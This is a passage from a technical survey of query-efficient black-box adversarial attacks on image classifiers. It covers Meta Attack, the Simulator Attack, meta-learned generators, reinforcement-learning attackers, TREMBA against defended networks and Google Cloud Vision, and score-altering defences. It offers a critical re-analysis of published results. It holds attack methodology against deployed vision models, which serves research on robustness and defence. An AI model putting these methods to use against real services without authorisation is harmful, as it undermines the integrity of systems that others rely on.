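TREMBA's decoder keeps the same weights throughout an attack, so it can't adapt when the target behaves differently from the surrogates. Meta Attack and the Simulator Attack also start with a network trained in advance, but the attacker keeps training it on the target's outputs during the attack. Meta Attack's network predicts the target's gradient, while the Simulator predicts the target's class scores. Both use meta-learning, which trains a network to adapt quickly to new tasks. At its best, the Simulator Attack needs about half as many queries as Bandits, although meta-learning seems to contribute only a small part of that reduction.

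### Starting weights that adapt quickly

Meta-learning looks for weights that do well after a few more training steps on the next task, whereas ordinary training looks for weights that do well on average over all the training tasks. It uses two nested updates. The inner update starts from the shared weights θ and takes a few training steps on one task, which gives adapted weights θ′. The outer update then changes θ so that the next round of adaptation produces weights that perform better.

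A model with a single weight *w* shows the difference between ordinary training and meta-learning. Suppose task A has the loss ½*w*² and task B has the loss 0.05(*w* − 10)². The best weight is 0 for A and 10 for B, but B's loss is much flatter, so training on B moves the weight slowly. Ordinary training on both tasks together ends at *w* ≈ 0.9. From there, five training steps on A with a learning rate of 0.5 bring the weight close to 0, but five steps on B bring it only to 3.0. Meta-learning that takes those five steps into account would start at *w* ≈ 9.8 instead. Five steps then bring the weight to 0.3 on A or 9.9 on B, and the two losses add up to about 0.05, compared with 2.5 after ordinary training and the same five steps.

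In an attack, each task is a different classifier, and the new task is the target model. The attacker can make only a few queries, so a network that adapts from little data should be useful.

### Meta Attack: predicting the gradient

Du, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Query-efficient Meta Attack to Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small autoencoder-like network to map an image to a gradient of the same size. They trained it on 10,000 images, each paired with its true gradient on several classifiers to which the attacker has full access. For the CIFAR-10 attack, these classifiers were two VGG networks and GoogLeNet, and the target was a ResNet-18.

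The inner update trains the network to match the gradients of one classifier *i*, with squared error as the loss. The outer update follows a method called Reptile, which moves the shared weights towards the average of the adapted ones:

$$\theta \;\leftarrow\; \theta+\frac{\beta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\theta_i'-\theta),$$

where *n* is the number of classifiers and β is a learning rate. If each inner update takes only one step, θ′ᵢ − θ is just a multiple of the gradient of that task's loss, and Reptile is the same as ordinary training on the average loss. The pseudocode shows a single step, although the text allows for several.

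The attack alternates between measuring slopes and predicting them:

1. Every fifth iteration, take the 500 pixel values with the largest entries in the last gradient and measure their slopes, with two queries each.
2. Train the network for a few steps to match these measurements.
3. In the other iterations, use the network's prediction instead, which needs no queries.
4. Each time, change the selected pixel values along the gradient, and stop if the label changes.

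Each iteration that measures gradient values takes 1,000 queries, compared with 6,144 to measure the full gradient for a CIFAR-10 image. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes and 64 × 64 images, Du and colleagues took measurements every third iteration. Measuring the full gradient for one of these images would take 24,576 queries.

Each cell in the next table gives the success rate and the mean number of queries in their tests.

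| Test | Meta Attack | AutoZOOM | Bandits |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, untargeted | 94%, 1,583 | 100%, 3,112 | 91%, 4,491 |
| Tiny ImageNet, VGG19, untargeted | 99%, 3,278 | 100%, 8,904 | 78%, 9,159 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, targeted | 93%, 3,667 | 100%, 9,082 | – |
| Tiny ImageNet, VGG19, targeted | 54%, 11,498 | 87%, 53,778 | – |

*Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, highlights the queries Meta Attack saves in targeted attacks, but its performance also suffers most there. On Tiny ImageNet, its targeted attacks succeeded on only 54% of images, and on CIFAR-10 their perturbations were about 50% larger than AutoZOOM's in the ℓ2 norm. Du and colleagues' claim that Meta Attack saves queries without sacrificing performance is therefore fair for the untargeted tests but not the targeted ones.

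The network works well on images from a dataset it wasn't trained on. Du and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-10 and used it to attack VGG19 on Tiny ImageNet. The untargeted attack needed 3,624 queries, only 11% more than with a network trained on Tiny ImageNet.

### Why Meta Attack did badly in later tests

Ma, Chen and Yong (2020) got very different results when they tested Meta Attack against their own Simulator Attack in *Simulating Unknown Target Models for Query-Efficient Black-box Attacks*. In untargeted ℓ2 attacks on PyramidNet-272, a CIFAR-10 classifier, Meta Attack averaged 2,359 queries, compared with 200 for NES and 151 for Bandits. On Tiny ImageNet under ℓ∞, Meta Attack succeeded on 34% to 71% of images, while Bandits succeeded on 94% to 99%.

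Ma and colleagues blame the many queries needed to measure slopes one pixel value at a time, as ZOO does. They also argue that a small network can't predict a large gradient accurately, especially when it has been trained only on clean images, not the slightly altered ones that arise during an attack.

The more convincing explanation is that measuring gradients takes many queries. Meta Attack's predicted gradients were reasonably accurate. In untargeted attacks on Tiny ImageNet, Du and colleagues found that they had a mean cosine similarity of 0.36 with the true gradients, close to the 0.40 that ZOO reached with almost eight times as many queries. But Bandits succeeds with much less accurate gradients, and Meta Attack uses queries to get accuracy that an attack doesn't need. Even when it measures only 125 pixel values at a time, as in Ma and colleagues' experiments, one round takes 250 queries,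 more than Bandits needed on average for a whole attack.

The tests also suited Meta Attack poorly. Reducing the number of measured values from 500 to 125 probably lowered its success rate, since Du and colleagues found that success rises with this number. Ma and colleagues also had to add support for the ℓ∞ norm. Their ℓ2 limit of 4.6 is very loose for a CIFAR-10 image. It allows a typical change of 21 brightness steps out of 255 in every pixel value, and the entire ℓ∞ ball used in their other tests fits inside it. Meta Attack looks for small changes, which such a loose limit does not reward. Its perturbations averaged 0.34 in the original paper, if both papers scaled pixel values in the same way.

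A third group also got poor results with Meta Attack. In *Generalizable Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Meta Learning* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), Meta Attack needed more queries than NES on three of four CIFAR-10 networks in untargeted ℓ∞ attacks. In targeted attacks on ImageNet, it succeeded on only 10% to 34% of images.

### Training the Simulator on recorded attacks

Ma and colleagues' Simulator predicts class scores instead of gradients. If it can reproduce the target's scores, the attacker can send it some of the queries that would otherwise go to the target. The attacker trains it on data from attacks on other networks, using 14 networks for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 16 for Tiny ImageNet.

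Each training task is the record of one attack. The attacker picks an image and one of the networks at random, runs Bandits and saves 100 pairs of probes along with the network's logits, the raw class scores, for every probe. The Simulator, a ResNet-34, then trains as follows:

1. Start from the shared weights θ and train for 12 steps on the first 50 pairs. This is the inner update, and it gives θ′.
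2. Use θ′ to predict the logits for the last 50 pairs, and compute the loss.
3. Do this for 30 tasks, each time starting again from θ.
4. Change θ in the direction that reduces the average loss from step 2. This is the outer update.

Unlike Reptile's, this outer update differentiates the loss through the training steps that led from θ to θ′. It therefore moves θ toward values from which training on the early part of an attack helps the network predict the later part.

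The loss is the squared difference between the Simulator's logits *p̂* and the recorded logits *p*, for both probes in each of the *n* pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\|\hat p_{i,1}-p_{i,1}\|^2+\|\hat p_{i,2}-p_{i,2}\|^2\Big).$$

Bandits needs the small difference in loss between the two probes in a pair. The probes are almost identical and usually get the same label, so matching only the top label would not be enough.

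However, Bandits uses the difference between the two losses in a pair, which this training loss doesn't directly measure. Suppose the target's losses for a pair are 2.00 and 2.01. A simulator that predicts 3.00 and 3.01 is far off on both but gets the difference exactly right. One that predicts 2.01 and 2.00 is very close on both, but it reverses the sign of the difference and sends the attack in the wrong direction. A training loss that also compared the differences within pairs might produce a more useful simulator.

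Training makes three passes over 30,000 tasks and takes 72 hours on one Nvidia V100, a data-centre graphics processor. The records contain six million queries, all sent to the attacker's own networks rather than to the target. The attacker also needs the 14 or 16 trained classifiers.

### The attack loop

The attack is Bandits, except that the Simulator answers most of the probes:

1. For the first ten iterations, send both probes of each pair to the target and store them with the target's logits.
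2. From then on, send only every fifth pair to the target. Store it in place of the oldest of the ten stored pairs, and train the Simulator on the stored pairs for a few steps.
3. In the other four iterations, give the pair to the Simulator and use its logits.
4. After every pair, whichever model answered it, update the gradient guess and move the image as Bandits does.

Take an attack of 110 iterations. The first ten go to the target, and so do 20 of the remaining 100. At two queries each, the attack makes

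$$2\times(10+20)=60$$

queries, where Bandits would make 220. This is a reduction by a factor of 3.7. The factor is lower for shorter attacks, because the first ten iterations save nothing, and approaches 5 for very long ones.

This count leaves out the queries needed to check whether the image already fools the target, which the Simulator can't determine. Checking after each of the 110 iterations would raise the totals to 170 and 330, making the larger only 1.9 times the smaller. An attacker can avoid most of these checks by using the labels the target returns for the probes. Ma and colleagues' pseudocode includes no checks, so the estimates below assume that their published figures count only the pairs.

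### Why the measured saving is smaller

In untargeted ℓ2 attacks on PyramidNet-272, the Simulator Attack averaged 92 queries and Bandits averaged 151, a reduction by a factor of only 1.6. The reduction was small partly because the attacks were short. A mean of 151 queries corresponds to about 75 iterations of Bandits. If the Simulator's outputs had been as good as the target's, the same number of iterations would have taken about 46 queries, so the largest reduction to expect was a factor of about 3.3.

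The rest must come from the simulator's imperfect answers. At 92 queries, the Simulator Attack runs for about 190 iterations, 2.5 times as many as Bandits. The gap is smaller at the median, where Bandits took 110 queries (55 iterations) and the Simulator Attack took 52 (about 90 iterations). Simulated steps make less progress than real ones, but they still help because they use no queries.

Training is also easier for the Simulator than an attack, because it adapts to 50 recorded pairs in training but never has more than ten in an attack.

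### Results on undefended models

Ma and colleagues attacked 1,000 images from each dataset, with a budget of 10,000 queries. The first table gives the mean number of queries for untargeted ℓ2 attacks on four CIFAR-10 classifiers. GDAS is a network designed by automated search, and WRN stands for wide residual network. Bandits, P-RGF and the Simulator Attack succeeded on every image.

| Attack | PyramidNet-272 | GDAS | WRN-28 | WRN-40 |
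|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Attack | 2,359 | 1,611 | 1,853 | 1,707 |
| NES | 200 | 123 | 159 | 154 |
| Bandits | 151 | 66 | 107 | 98 |
| P-RGF | 64 | 40 | 76 | 73 |
| Simulator Attack | 92 | 34 | 48 | 51 |

P-RGF needed the fewest queries on PyramidNet-272, with a single ResNet-110 as its surrogate and no meta-learning. The Simulator Attack needed 15% to 37% fewer queries on the other three networks.

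The ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 is much tighter. Under it, the Simulator Attack had a lower success rate than Bandits on all four CIFAR-10 target models, so the last two columns of the next table count each failure as 10,000 queries. The figures for targeted attacks on CIFAR come from a version that queries the target model every third iteration instead of every fifth.

| Test | Bandits | Simulator Attack | Bandits, with failures | Simulator Attack, with failures |
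|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, PyramidNet-272 | 99.6%, 1,015 | 96.5%, 779 | 1,051 | 1,102 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, WRN-28 | 99.4%, 611 | 98.1%, 466 | 667 | 647 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, PyramidNet-272 | 100%, 266 | 100%, 129 | 266 | 129 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ℓ∞, ResNeXt-101 (32×4d) | 94.1%, 1,737 | 96.8%, 1,380 | 2,225 | 1,656 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, targeted, PyramidNet-272 | 99.7%, 852 | 99.1%, 896 | 879 | 978 |
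| CIFAR-100, ℓ2, targeted, PyramidNet-272 | 99.6%, 1,442 | 99.3%, 921 | 1,476 | 985 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ℓ2, targeted, ResNeXt-101 (32×4d) | 72.2%, 3,550 | 84.9%, 2,558 | 5,343 | 3,682 |

On CIFAR-10, the reduction in queries under ℓ∞ disappears on PyramidNet-272 and nearly disappears on WRN-28. The results are better on the datasets with more classes. In targeted attacks on Tiny ImageNet, the Simulator Attack raises the success rate by 5 to 13 percentage points and uses fewer queries. One possible reason is that each reply from the target contains 100 or 200 logits instead of 10, which gives the Simulator more to learn from.

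Querying the target more often matters most in targeted attacks. In ℓ2 attacks on the CIFAR-10 network WRN-28, querying it every third iteration instead of every fifth raised the success rate from 96.4% to 98.5% and the mean number of queries from 836 to 990.

Ma and colleagues overstate the difference between the target and training architectures when they call them completely different. The Tiny ImageNet Simulator learned from DenseNet-161, DenseNet-169 and DenseNet-201, and one of its targets was DenseNet-121. The similarity doesn't seem to have inflated the results, though, because the savings on DenseNet-121 were no larger than on the two ResNeXt targets.

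The abstract claims a reduction in queries of "several orders of magnitude" compared with the baseline, which the paper identifies as Bandits. The results section claims a reduction of up to a factor of two, which matches the tables. The larger claim can't be true of this attack at these settings, because at least a fifth of the query pairs go to the target model, so even a perfect simulator could not cut the queries by more than a factor of five.

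### How much of the saving comes from meta-learning

Ma and colleagues tested this by running the same attack loop on PyramidNet-272 with three different simulators.

| Simulator | Mean queries | Median queries | Highest number of queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 105 | 52 | 1,470 |
| Trained on the same data without meta-learning | 102 | 52 | 1,374 |
| Meta-trained | 92 | 52 | 834 |

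Bandits averaged 151 queries on this target, 59 more than the full method. The untrained network accounts for 46 of the 59 queries saved (78%), ordinary training for another three, and meta-learning for the remaining ten. The median is the same for all three versions, so three days of training made no difference on the typical image. The fall in the highest query count suggests that training helped only on harder images.

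A network that starts untrained can answer queries because the attacker trains it on the stored pairs after the first ten iterations. All the probes lie close together, and a rough fit to the target's logits may be enough in that small region.

Another explanation is that the extra steps matter more than the simulated outputs. Bandits carries its gradient estimate from one iteration to the next, so even when the Simulator's outputs are useless, the image may keep moving in a direction supported by the target's earlier outputs. This would help most if Bandits was moving too slowly to begin with. Under ℓ2, each step had a length of 0.1 and the limit was 4.6, so reaching the edge of the ball took at least 46 steps, or 92 queries. Larger steps might have saved many of those queries without a simulator.

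To test this, one could run Bandits with a larger step size and, separately, repeat each Bandits step four times with the gradient guess unchanged. The published ablation includes neither of these simple controls. The ablation also covers only one target and the easiest kind of attack, so meta-learning could matter more in targeted attacks, where there is more room for improvement.

Du and colleagues' ablation of Meta Attack leaves a similar doubt. Across three datasets, the meta-trained network used 30% fewer queries than one with random starting weights. On MNIST, an autoencoder with ordinary training needed 1,899 queries, against 1,103 for the meta-trained network. But the ordinary autoencoder had learned from only one classifier, so the gap may come from the number of classifiers rather than from meta-learning. In the same test, a network meta-trained on gradients estimated by ZOO needed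 1,130 queries, almost as few as one trained on true gradients. An attacker can therefore prepare Meta Attack using classifiers whose weights are hidden, provided that the queries used to estimate their gradients don't count toward the attacker's query limit.

### Meta-learned generators

In Yin and colleagues' Meta Conditional Generator (MCG), the tasks are images rather than classifiers. MCG uses many attacks on a single surrogate to learn how to adapt a perturbation generator to a new image. The generator is a conditional flow like the one in CG-Attack, and training uses Reptile with four inner steps.

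To attack a new image, MCG first trains the surrogate's last three layers on the logits that the target returned in earlier attacks. It then adapts the generator to the image, using only the surrogate, and samples a perturbation. If the perturbation doesn't fool the target, MCG uses it as the starting point for an existing attack such as Square Attack or SignHunter. Unlike MCG, the Simulator Attack doesn't reuse the target's logits from earlier images.

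Starting from MCG's perturbation cut Square Attack's queries considerably in Yin and colleagues' ℓ∞ tests. Each cell gives the mean over successful attacks.

| Test | Square Attack | With MCG |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-19, untargeted | 342 | 58 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-19, targeted | 827 | 142 |
| ImageNet, Inception-v3, untargeted | 211 | 124 |
| ImageNet, Inception-v3, targeted | 1,789 | 1,455 |

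The median untargeted attack on CIFAR-10 needed one query, so the first perturbation fooled the target model on more than half of the images. The gain was smallest for targeted attacks on ImageNet, at 19%. Even that test favoured MCG, because the images came from only ten classes and the generator had trained on other images from those classes.

MCG still helped when the surrogate and target had no classes in common. With a generator and surrogate trained on CIFAR-10, it reduced the mean number of queries for untargeted Square Attack on a CIFAR-100 ResNet-18 from 104 to 48.

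In the ablation, on two ImageNet networks, meta-training made a larger difference than it had in the Simulator Attack. The first perturbation fooled ResNet-18 on 35.2% of images when it came from a flow that had only learned to copy finished perturbations, and on 57.9% after meta-training. But the meta-trained version also trained directly on the attack loss and adapted to each image, so the comparison again doesn't isolate meta-learning. Adding the target's earlier replies raised the rate only to 60.1%, though it also reduced Square Attack's mean query count from 35 to 32. This step needs no extra queries, since the attacker already has the replies.

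*Boosting Black-Box Adversarial Attacks with Meta Learning* (2022) describes a simpler attack that doesn't use a generator. It learns one perturbation for each target label in advance and adds it to every image. If this doesn't produce the chosen label, the attack continues from there with random probes like those of RGF.

### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, to choose actions that earn a high reward. An attacker can use it to learn a procedure for making perturbations instead of designing one by hand. Sarkar and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to fool classifiers by adding Gaussian noise in *Measuring Robustness with Black-Box Adversarial Attack Using Reinforcement Learning*. In untargeted ℓ2 attacks on three ImageNet networks, they report 31% to 42% fewer queries than Square Attack and a success rate of 100%. They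 describe their perturbation sizes only as competitive, so part of the reduction in queries may come from larger perturbations.

Their later attack, RLAB, lets the user choose the kind of distortion. *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that, at each step, adds distortion to sensitive regions and removes it from regions where it has little effect. Removing distortion leaves room for more useful changes elsewhere.

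Domico, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Agents*, criticize most earlier attacks for treating each image separately. Their agent uses its experience from past attacks to improve later ones. MCG stores the target's replies for the same reason.

The newest of these attacks uses no advance training. Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, introduced RIBA, which trains a new agent for every image. The agent's actor is a normal distribution over perturbations, with a mean and a spread for each value. Its critic is a tiny network that learns to predict how well a perturbation will work. After each query, RIBA trains the critic for 40 steps on the results so far, then adjusts the actor for 120 steps using the critic's predictions. The critic serves the same purpose as the Simulator, but it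 starts untrained and predicts a single number instead of all the class scores.

Krone and colleagues compared RIBA with Square Attack in untargeted ℓ∞ attacks, with ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.05 on ImageNet. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer. Each cell gives the success rate, then the mean and median number of queries.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, Inception-v3 | ImageNet, ViT-B/16 |
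|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 100%, 147, 67 | 99.6%, 221, 31 | 99.9%, 204, 102 |
| RIBA | 100%, 107, 50 | 99.2%, 239, 66 | 100%, 311, 79 |

RIBA's clearest win is on the CIFAR-10 network that Krone and colleagues used to tune its settings. On ImageNet the results are mixed. Krone and colleagues argue that RIBA is better on difficult images, and on Inception-v3 the hardest 5% took a mean of 2,069 queries, against 2,779 for Square Attack. The transformer results suggest the opposite. RIBA's median query count was lower than Square Attack's but its mean was 52% higher, so its hard cases there must have taken more queries.

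The choice of reward had a large effect. RIBA's reward is Square Attack's margin with the sign reversed, computed from the logarithms of the class probabilities. When Krone and colleagues used the plain probabilities instead, the mean number of queries on CIFAR-10 rose from 107 to 579, a much larger difference than the one between RIBA and Square Attack.

RIBA can also test several perturbations at once before it trains again. With eight at a time, it needed an average of 24 calls to the target, containing about 190 queries in total. This would save time when a service responds slowly but accepts many images per call. NES can also send the 50 probes it uses for each step as a batch, although Krone and colleagues say that only RIBA can batch queries for a single image.

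## Results on defended models and a commercial service

Most of the query counts so far come from networks with no defence. Defences against these attacks fall into three broad groups. Adversarial training changes the network itself. At each training step, the developer attacks the current network and then trains it to label the perturbed images correctly. With θ for the network's weights, this amounts to

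$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L_\theta(x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

Training takes much longer this way, and the network usually becomes less accurate on ordinary images.

Input purification cleans each image before it reaches the classifier, without changing the classifier. For example, it may compress and rebuild the image. The aim is to remove the perturbation but keep the object recognizable.

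Score-altering defences keep the predicted label but change the scores, so an attacker can't tell whether a perturbation has brought the classifier closer to a mistake.

### Parsimonious against adversarial training

Moon and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network that Madry's group had adversarially trained and released. They used 1,000 images that the network classified correctly, with ε set to 8 brightness steps out of 255 and a limit of 20,000 queries. Parsimonious, which searches for the best combination of +ε and −ε, began with blocks 4 pixels wide. It therefore had 192 choices between +ε and −ε to make, the same number as on ImageNet. The query counts cover only successful attacks.

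| Attack | Success rate | Mean queries | Median queries | Mean queries, images NES solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 29.5% | 2,872 | 900 | 2,872 |
| Bandits | 38.6% | 1,877 | 459 | 520 |
| Parsimonious | 48.0% | 1,261 | 356 | 247 |
| White-box PGD | 47.2% | 20 gradient steps | – | – |

On the images that NES solved, Parsimonious needed less than half as many queries as Bandits. But every attack failed on more than half of the images. If each failure counts as the full budget of 20,000 queries, the averages are about 11,000 for Parsimonious, 13,000 for Bandits and 14,900 for NES. These averages depend far more on the success rate than on the number of queries per success. Half of Parsimonious's successes took 356 queries or fewer, under 2% of the budget, so on most images it either succeeded early or used the whole budget and failed.

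Parsimonious, a black-box attack, fooled more images than PGD, which had the true gradient, though the gap is only 0.8 percentage points, or eight images. Moon and colleagues present the PGD result as an upper bound, but it is only the number of images that one run of 20 fixed-size steps could fool. PGD follows the local slope and can get stuck where no small step raises the loss, even if the loss is higher elsewhere in the ε-ball. Parsimonious changes whole blocks from −ε to +ε, so it can jump past such points, and it had up to 20,000 queries to do so. More PGD steps, smaller steps or several starting points might well have put PGD ahead again.

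### TREMBA with defended surrogates

Huang and Zhang tested TREMBA, which searches the latent code of a generator trained to fool surrogates, on two defended networks. The CIFAR-10 target was a ResNeXt they had adversarially trained. The ImageNet target was a ResNeXt-101 with extra layers that remove noise from its internal features. The attacks were untargeted, with ε = 0.03125 and a budget of 50,000 queries. The query averages include the same penalty for failures as in their other tests.

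| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| NES | 32.17%, 24,521 | 29.72%, 26,526 |
| NES from surrogate's image | 32.92%, 20,735 | 32.84%, 20,446 |
| AutoZOOM | 33.70%, 14,870 | 38.75%, 14,605 |
| P-RGF | 22.37%, 25,818 | 32.51%, 17,926 |
| P-RGF from surrogate's image | 20.88%, 27,222 | 31.03%, 19,262 |
| TREMBA | 42.73%, 2,528 | 49.59%, 5,985 |
| TREMBA, optimized start | 41.56%, 4,994 | 50.41%, 4,771 |

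TREMBA's success rate was 9 to 11 percentage points above that of the best rival, AutoZOOM. On CIFAR-10, it also used the fewest queries per success. On ImageNet, its average query count was low only because the average penalizes failed attacks. Its successful attacks averaged roughly 5,300 queries, compared with about 4,000 for AutoZOOM and only a few hundred for P-RGF. These lower counts don't make the rivals better attacks, since they probably succeeded only on easier images. But the ImageNet result is evidence that TREMBA fools more images, not that it needs fewer queries to fool the same ones.

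AutoZOOM did better than NES here, although it had done much worse on undefended ImageNet networks. Huang and Zhang suspect that its smooth perturbations work better against defended models than against undefended ones.

The last row of the table shows a variant that improves the generator's first code by gradient descent on the surrogate before querying the target. A generator has more trouble fooling a defended surrogate, so its first code may not be the best one available. The variant raised the success rate at small query counts on both datasets, but by the end of the query budget it had an advantage only on ImageNet.

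All of these TREMBA results rely on defended surrogates. For CIFAR-10, the surrogate was the network released by Madry's group, and Huang and Zhang trained the target by the same method. For ImageNet, the surrogate and the target came from the same published set of defended models. The attacker must therefore know or guess which defence the target uses, and must have a similarly defended network to train the generator on. This is plausible when a company deploys a public model or follows a published recipe, but less so when the defence is private. The results don't show how well TREMBA would work with undefended surrogates. P-RGF used the same defended surrogates and gained little from them, so a defended surrogate isn't enough by itself.

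### The Simulator and input purification

The Simulator Attack, in which a model imitating the target answers most of the queries, gained less from its advance training when attacking adversarially trained networks. Ma and colleagues found that it used fewer queries than Bandits, but this is not a clear advantage because it also succeeded less often, at 32.3% against 34.8% on CIFAR-10 and 35.6% against 44.9% on CIFAR-100.

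The Simulator Attack did improve on Bandits against purification, possibly because a purified model still has an ordinary classifier behind the cleaning step, and the Simulator learned from attacks on other classifiers. Adversarial training changes how the model's scores respond to a perturbation, so a few recorded queries may not be enough for the Simulator to adapt.

### Google Cloud Vision

In 2019, Huang and Zhang also attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labelling service whose model they knew nothing about. They tried to replace the top label with any other, using ε = 0.05. Because the service was expensive, they used only ten images and stopped after 500 queries on each.

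| Attack | Success rate | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|
| NES | 70% | 245 |
| NES from surrogate's image | 70% | 114 |
| AutoZOOM | 20% | 410 |
| P-RGF | 50% | 324 |
| P-RGF from surrogate's image | 60% | 167 |
| TREMBA | 90% | 8 |

TREMBA succeeded on nine of the ten images and NES on seven. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to nearly 100% for TREMBA and from 35% to 93% for NES, so the test is too small to show which succeeds more often. It does show that TREMBA succeeds more often than AutoZOOM, because a gap of nine successes to two would rarely arise by chance.

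The difference in queries is more convincing, though part of it seems to come from the penalty for failures. If Huang and Zhang applied the same adjustment here, counting 500 queries for each missing success, NES averaged about 170 queries on the images it fooled, which is still far more than TREMBA's 8.

Most of TREMBA's advantage probably came from its first query. If each search step used 20 samples, as in the other tests, an average of 8 queries means at least six of the nine successes came from the starting perturbation alone. By the same reasoning, all six successes of P-RGF from the surrogate's image came at its first query. The test therefore measures how well perturbations transfer from public networks to a commercial one more than it measures how well the methods search with queries.

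Success was also easy to achieve in one respect, because a labelling service may have several correct labels for one picture, and any change in the top label counted, even from one reasonable description to another.

### The Dashed Line Defense

An earlier score-altering defence, Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), from 2022, divides the range of the margin, the gap between the top two scores, into intervals. Its simplest version reverses the order within each interval, so that a smaller true margin looks larger. But an attacker can then look for larger margins instead. A later version mixes rising and falling stretches, but *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) shows that an attack that switches direction when it stalls still succeeds.

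Their own defence, published in February 2026, breaks the relation between true and reported margins into many short pieces. Let *m* be the true margin, τ the length of an interval and *b* the start of the interval that contains *m*. The defence reports one of two values:

$$m_{\text{high}} = b+h\tau+(1-h)(m-b), \qquad m_{\text{low}} = b+h\tau-h(m-b).$$

The choice depends on the position of *m* within the interval and alternates many times along it. The tests used τ = 6 and *h* = 0.3, with 25 alternations.

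Suppose the true margin is 3.00, which the defence reports as 3.90. The attacker finds a better image with a true margin of 2.82, and keeps it because the defence reports 0.95. The next two images have true margins of 2.70 and 2.58, but the defence reports 3.69 and 1.03. Both are above 0.95, so the attacker rejects two images that are closer to success. The same happens with every further improvement within the interval.

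For a version that picks the high value at random with probability *p*, Fu and colleagues prove that an ordinary attack succeeds with probability at most

$$p^{\lfloor(\tau-s)/s\rfloor},$$

even with unlimited queries. Here *s* bounds how much a single step can change the margin, and the original margin must be at least τ. With *p* = 0.5, τ = 6 and *s* = 0.5, the limit is about 0.0005. In practice, Square Attack still fooled a defended WideResNet-50 on 27.7% of images, so the conditions can't have held for many of them. Its stripes and large squares can change the margin by much more than a small step would.

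Fu and colleagues tested only Square Attack and three variants adapted to such defences, because SignHunter and Bandits were too weak in their first trials to give useful results. The main test used 1,000 ImageNet images, ε = 0.05 under ℓ∞ and a budget of 2,500 queries. The table gives the share of images that each network still classified correctly. The "annealing" variant, which sometimes keeps an image that looks worse, was the most successful against the Dashed Line Defense.

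| Defence and attack | WideResNet-50 | RegNet-Y | MaxViT-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, ordinary attack | 1.6% | 3.1% | 15.1% |
| None, annealing | 58.1% | 61.5% | 78.0% |
| AAA with mixed slopes, ordinary attack | 52.4% | 61.7% | 70.5% |
| AAA with mixed slopes, most successful variant | 36.8% | 41.5% | 56.3% |
| Dashed Line, ordinary attack | 72.3% | 76.4% | 91.0% |
| Dashed Line, annealing | 60.9% | 66.3% | 81.4% |

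The Dashed Line Defense helps a great deal against the ordinary attack. The annealing results are harder to interpret, because annealing is a weak attack even against undefended networks. The defence raised accuracy under annealing by only 3 to 5 percentage points, and by about one point or nothing in a similar ℓ2 test. Fu and colleagues describe the outcome as a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing its method, but this applies only to the methods they tried. A better adaptive attack could lower the defended accuracy further.

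The defence never changes the predicted label, so it doesn't reduce accuracy, and it adds hardly any computing time. It may harm calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. With the tested settings, a true margin of 5.7 is reported as 0.09, which turns odds of about 300 to 1 between the top two classes into nearly even odds. Fu and colleagues limit the change in the margin to τ but don't measure calibration. A user who relies on the scores to decide which images need a human check could be badly misled.

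### Gradient confusion

In October 2026, Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, proposed a defence that uses the network's own gradients. Let ŷ be the true list of class probabilities and *f* its margin, and let ỹ and *f̃* be the reported versions. The defence looks for the reported list that solves

$$\min_{\tilde y}\; \nabla f\cdot\nabla\tilde f \qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \|\hat y-\tilde y\|_1\le 0.5 ,$$

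while keeping the same top label. An attacker who estimates a gradient from the reported scores should then get a misleading direction.

Javeri and colleagues tested it on untargeted attacks with a budget of 1,000 queries. The next table gives attack success rates on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. BruSLeAttack changes only a few pixels, and random logit scaling multiplies the raw scores by a random factor.

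| Attack | No defence | Gradient confusion | Best rival defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits, ℓ2 | 82.7% | 0.9% | 3.3% (AAA) |
| Bandits, ℓ∞ | 98.0% | 28.1% | 25.1% (random logit scaling) |
| Square Attack, ℓ2 | 87.8% | 4.2% | 9.8% (AAA) |
| Square Attack, ℓ∞ | 99.4% | 30.7% | 43.4% (AAA) |
| SignHunter, ℓ∞ | 99.0% | 14.5% | 21.1% (random logit scaling) |
| BruSLeAttack | 79.8% | 38.6% | 51.8% (random logit scaling) |

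It was less dominant on an ImageNet vision transformer, where Square Attack under ℓ∞ succeeded on 33.8% of images with gradient confusion and 26.7% with AAA. SignHunter succeeded on 21.4% and 15.1%, respectively.

Square Attack's remaining ℓ∞ successes on CIFAR-10 took only 11 queries on average. Changing the scores can disrupt a search, but it doesn't remove any adversarial examples, so a good first guess still works. For the same reason, neither of these 2026 defences should stop an attack that uses only labels, or a perturbation built on a surrogate model that transfers on the first query.

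The explanation for the defence's success is less convincing than the results. On ten ImageNet images, the average angle between the true and exposed gradients ranged from 24.5° to 84.4°, with many values near 50°. An angle below 90° means that following the exposed gradient in small steps still reduces the true margin. At 50° the cosine is 0.64, far higher than for most gradient estimates that succeed against undefended networks. The theorem about gradient-estimating attacks predicts a clear slowdown only if the two gradients point in opposing directions, which they didn't on average. For random search, the theory gives an error rate of about 50/180, or 28%, for very small steps. The reported scores may also jump between neighbouring images, and measuring the angle at one image wouldn't detect this.

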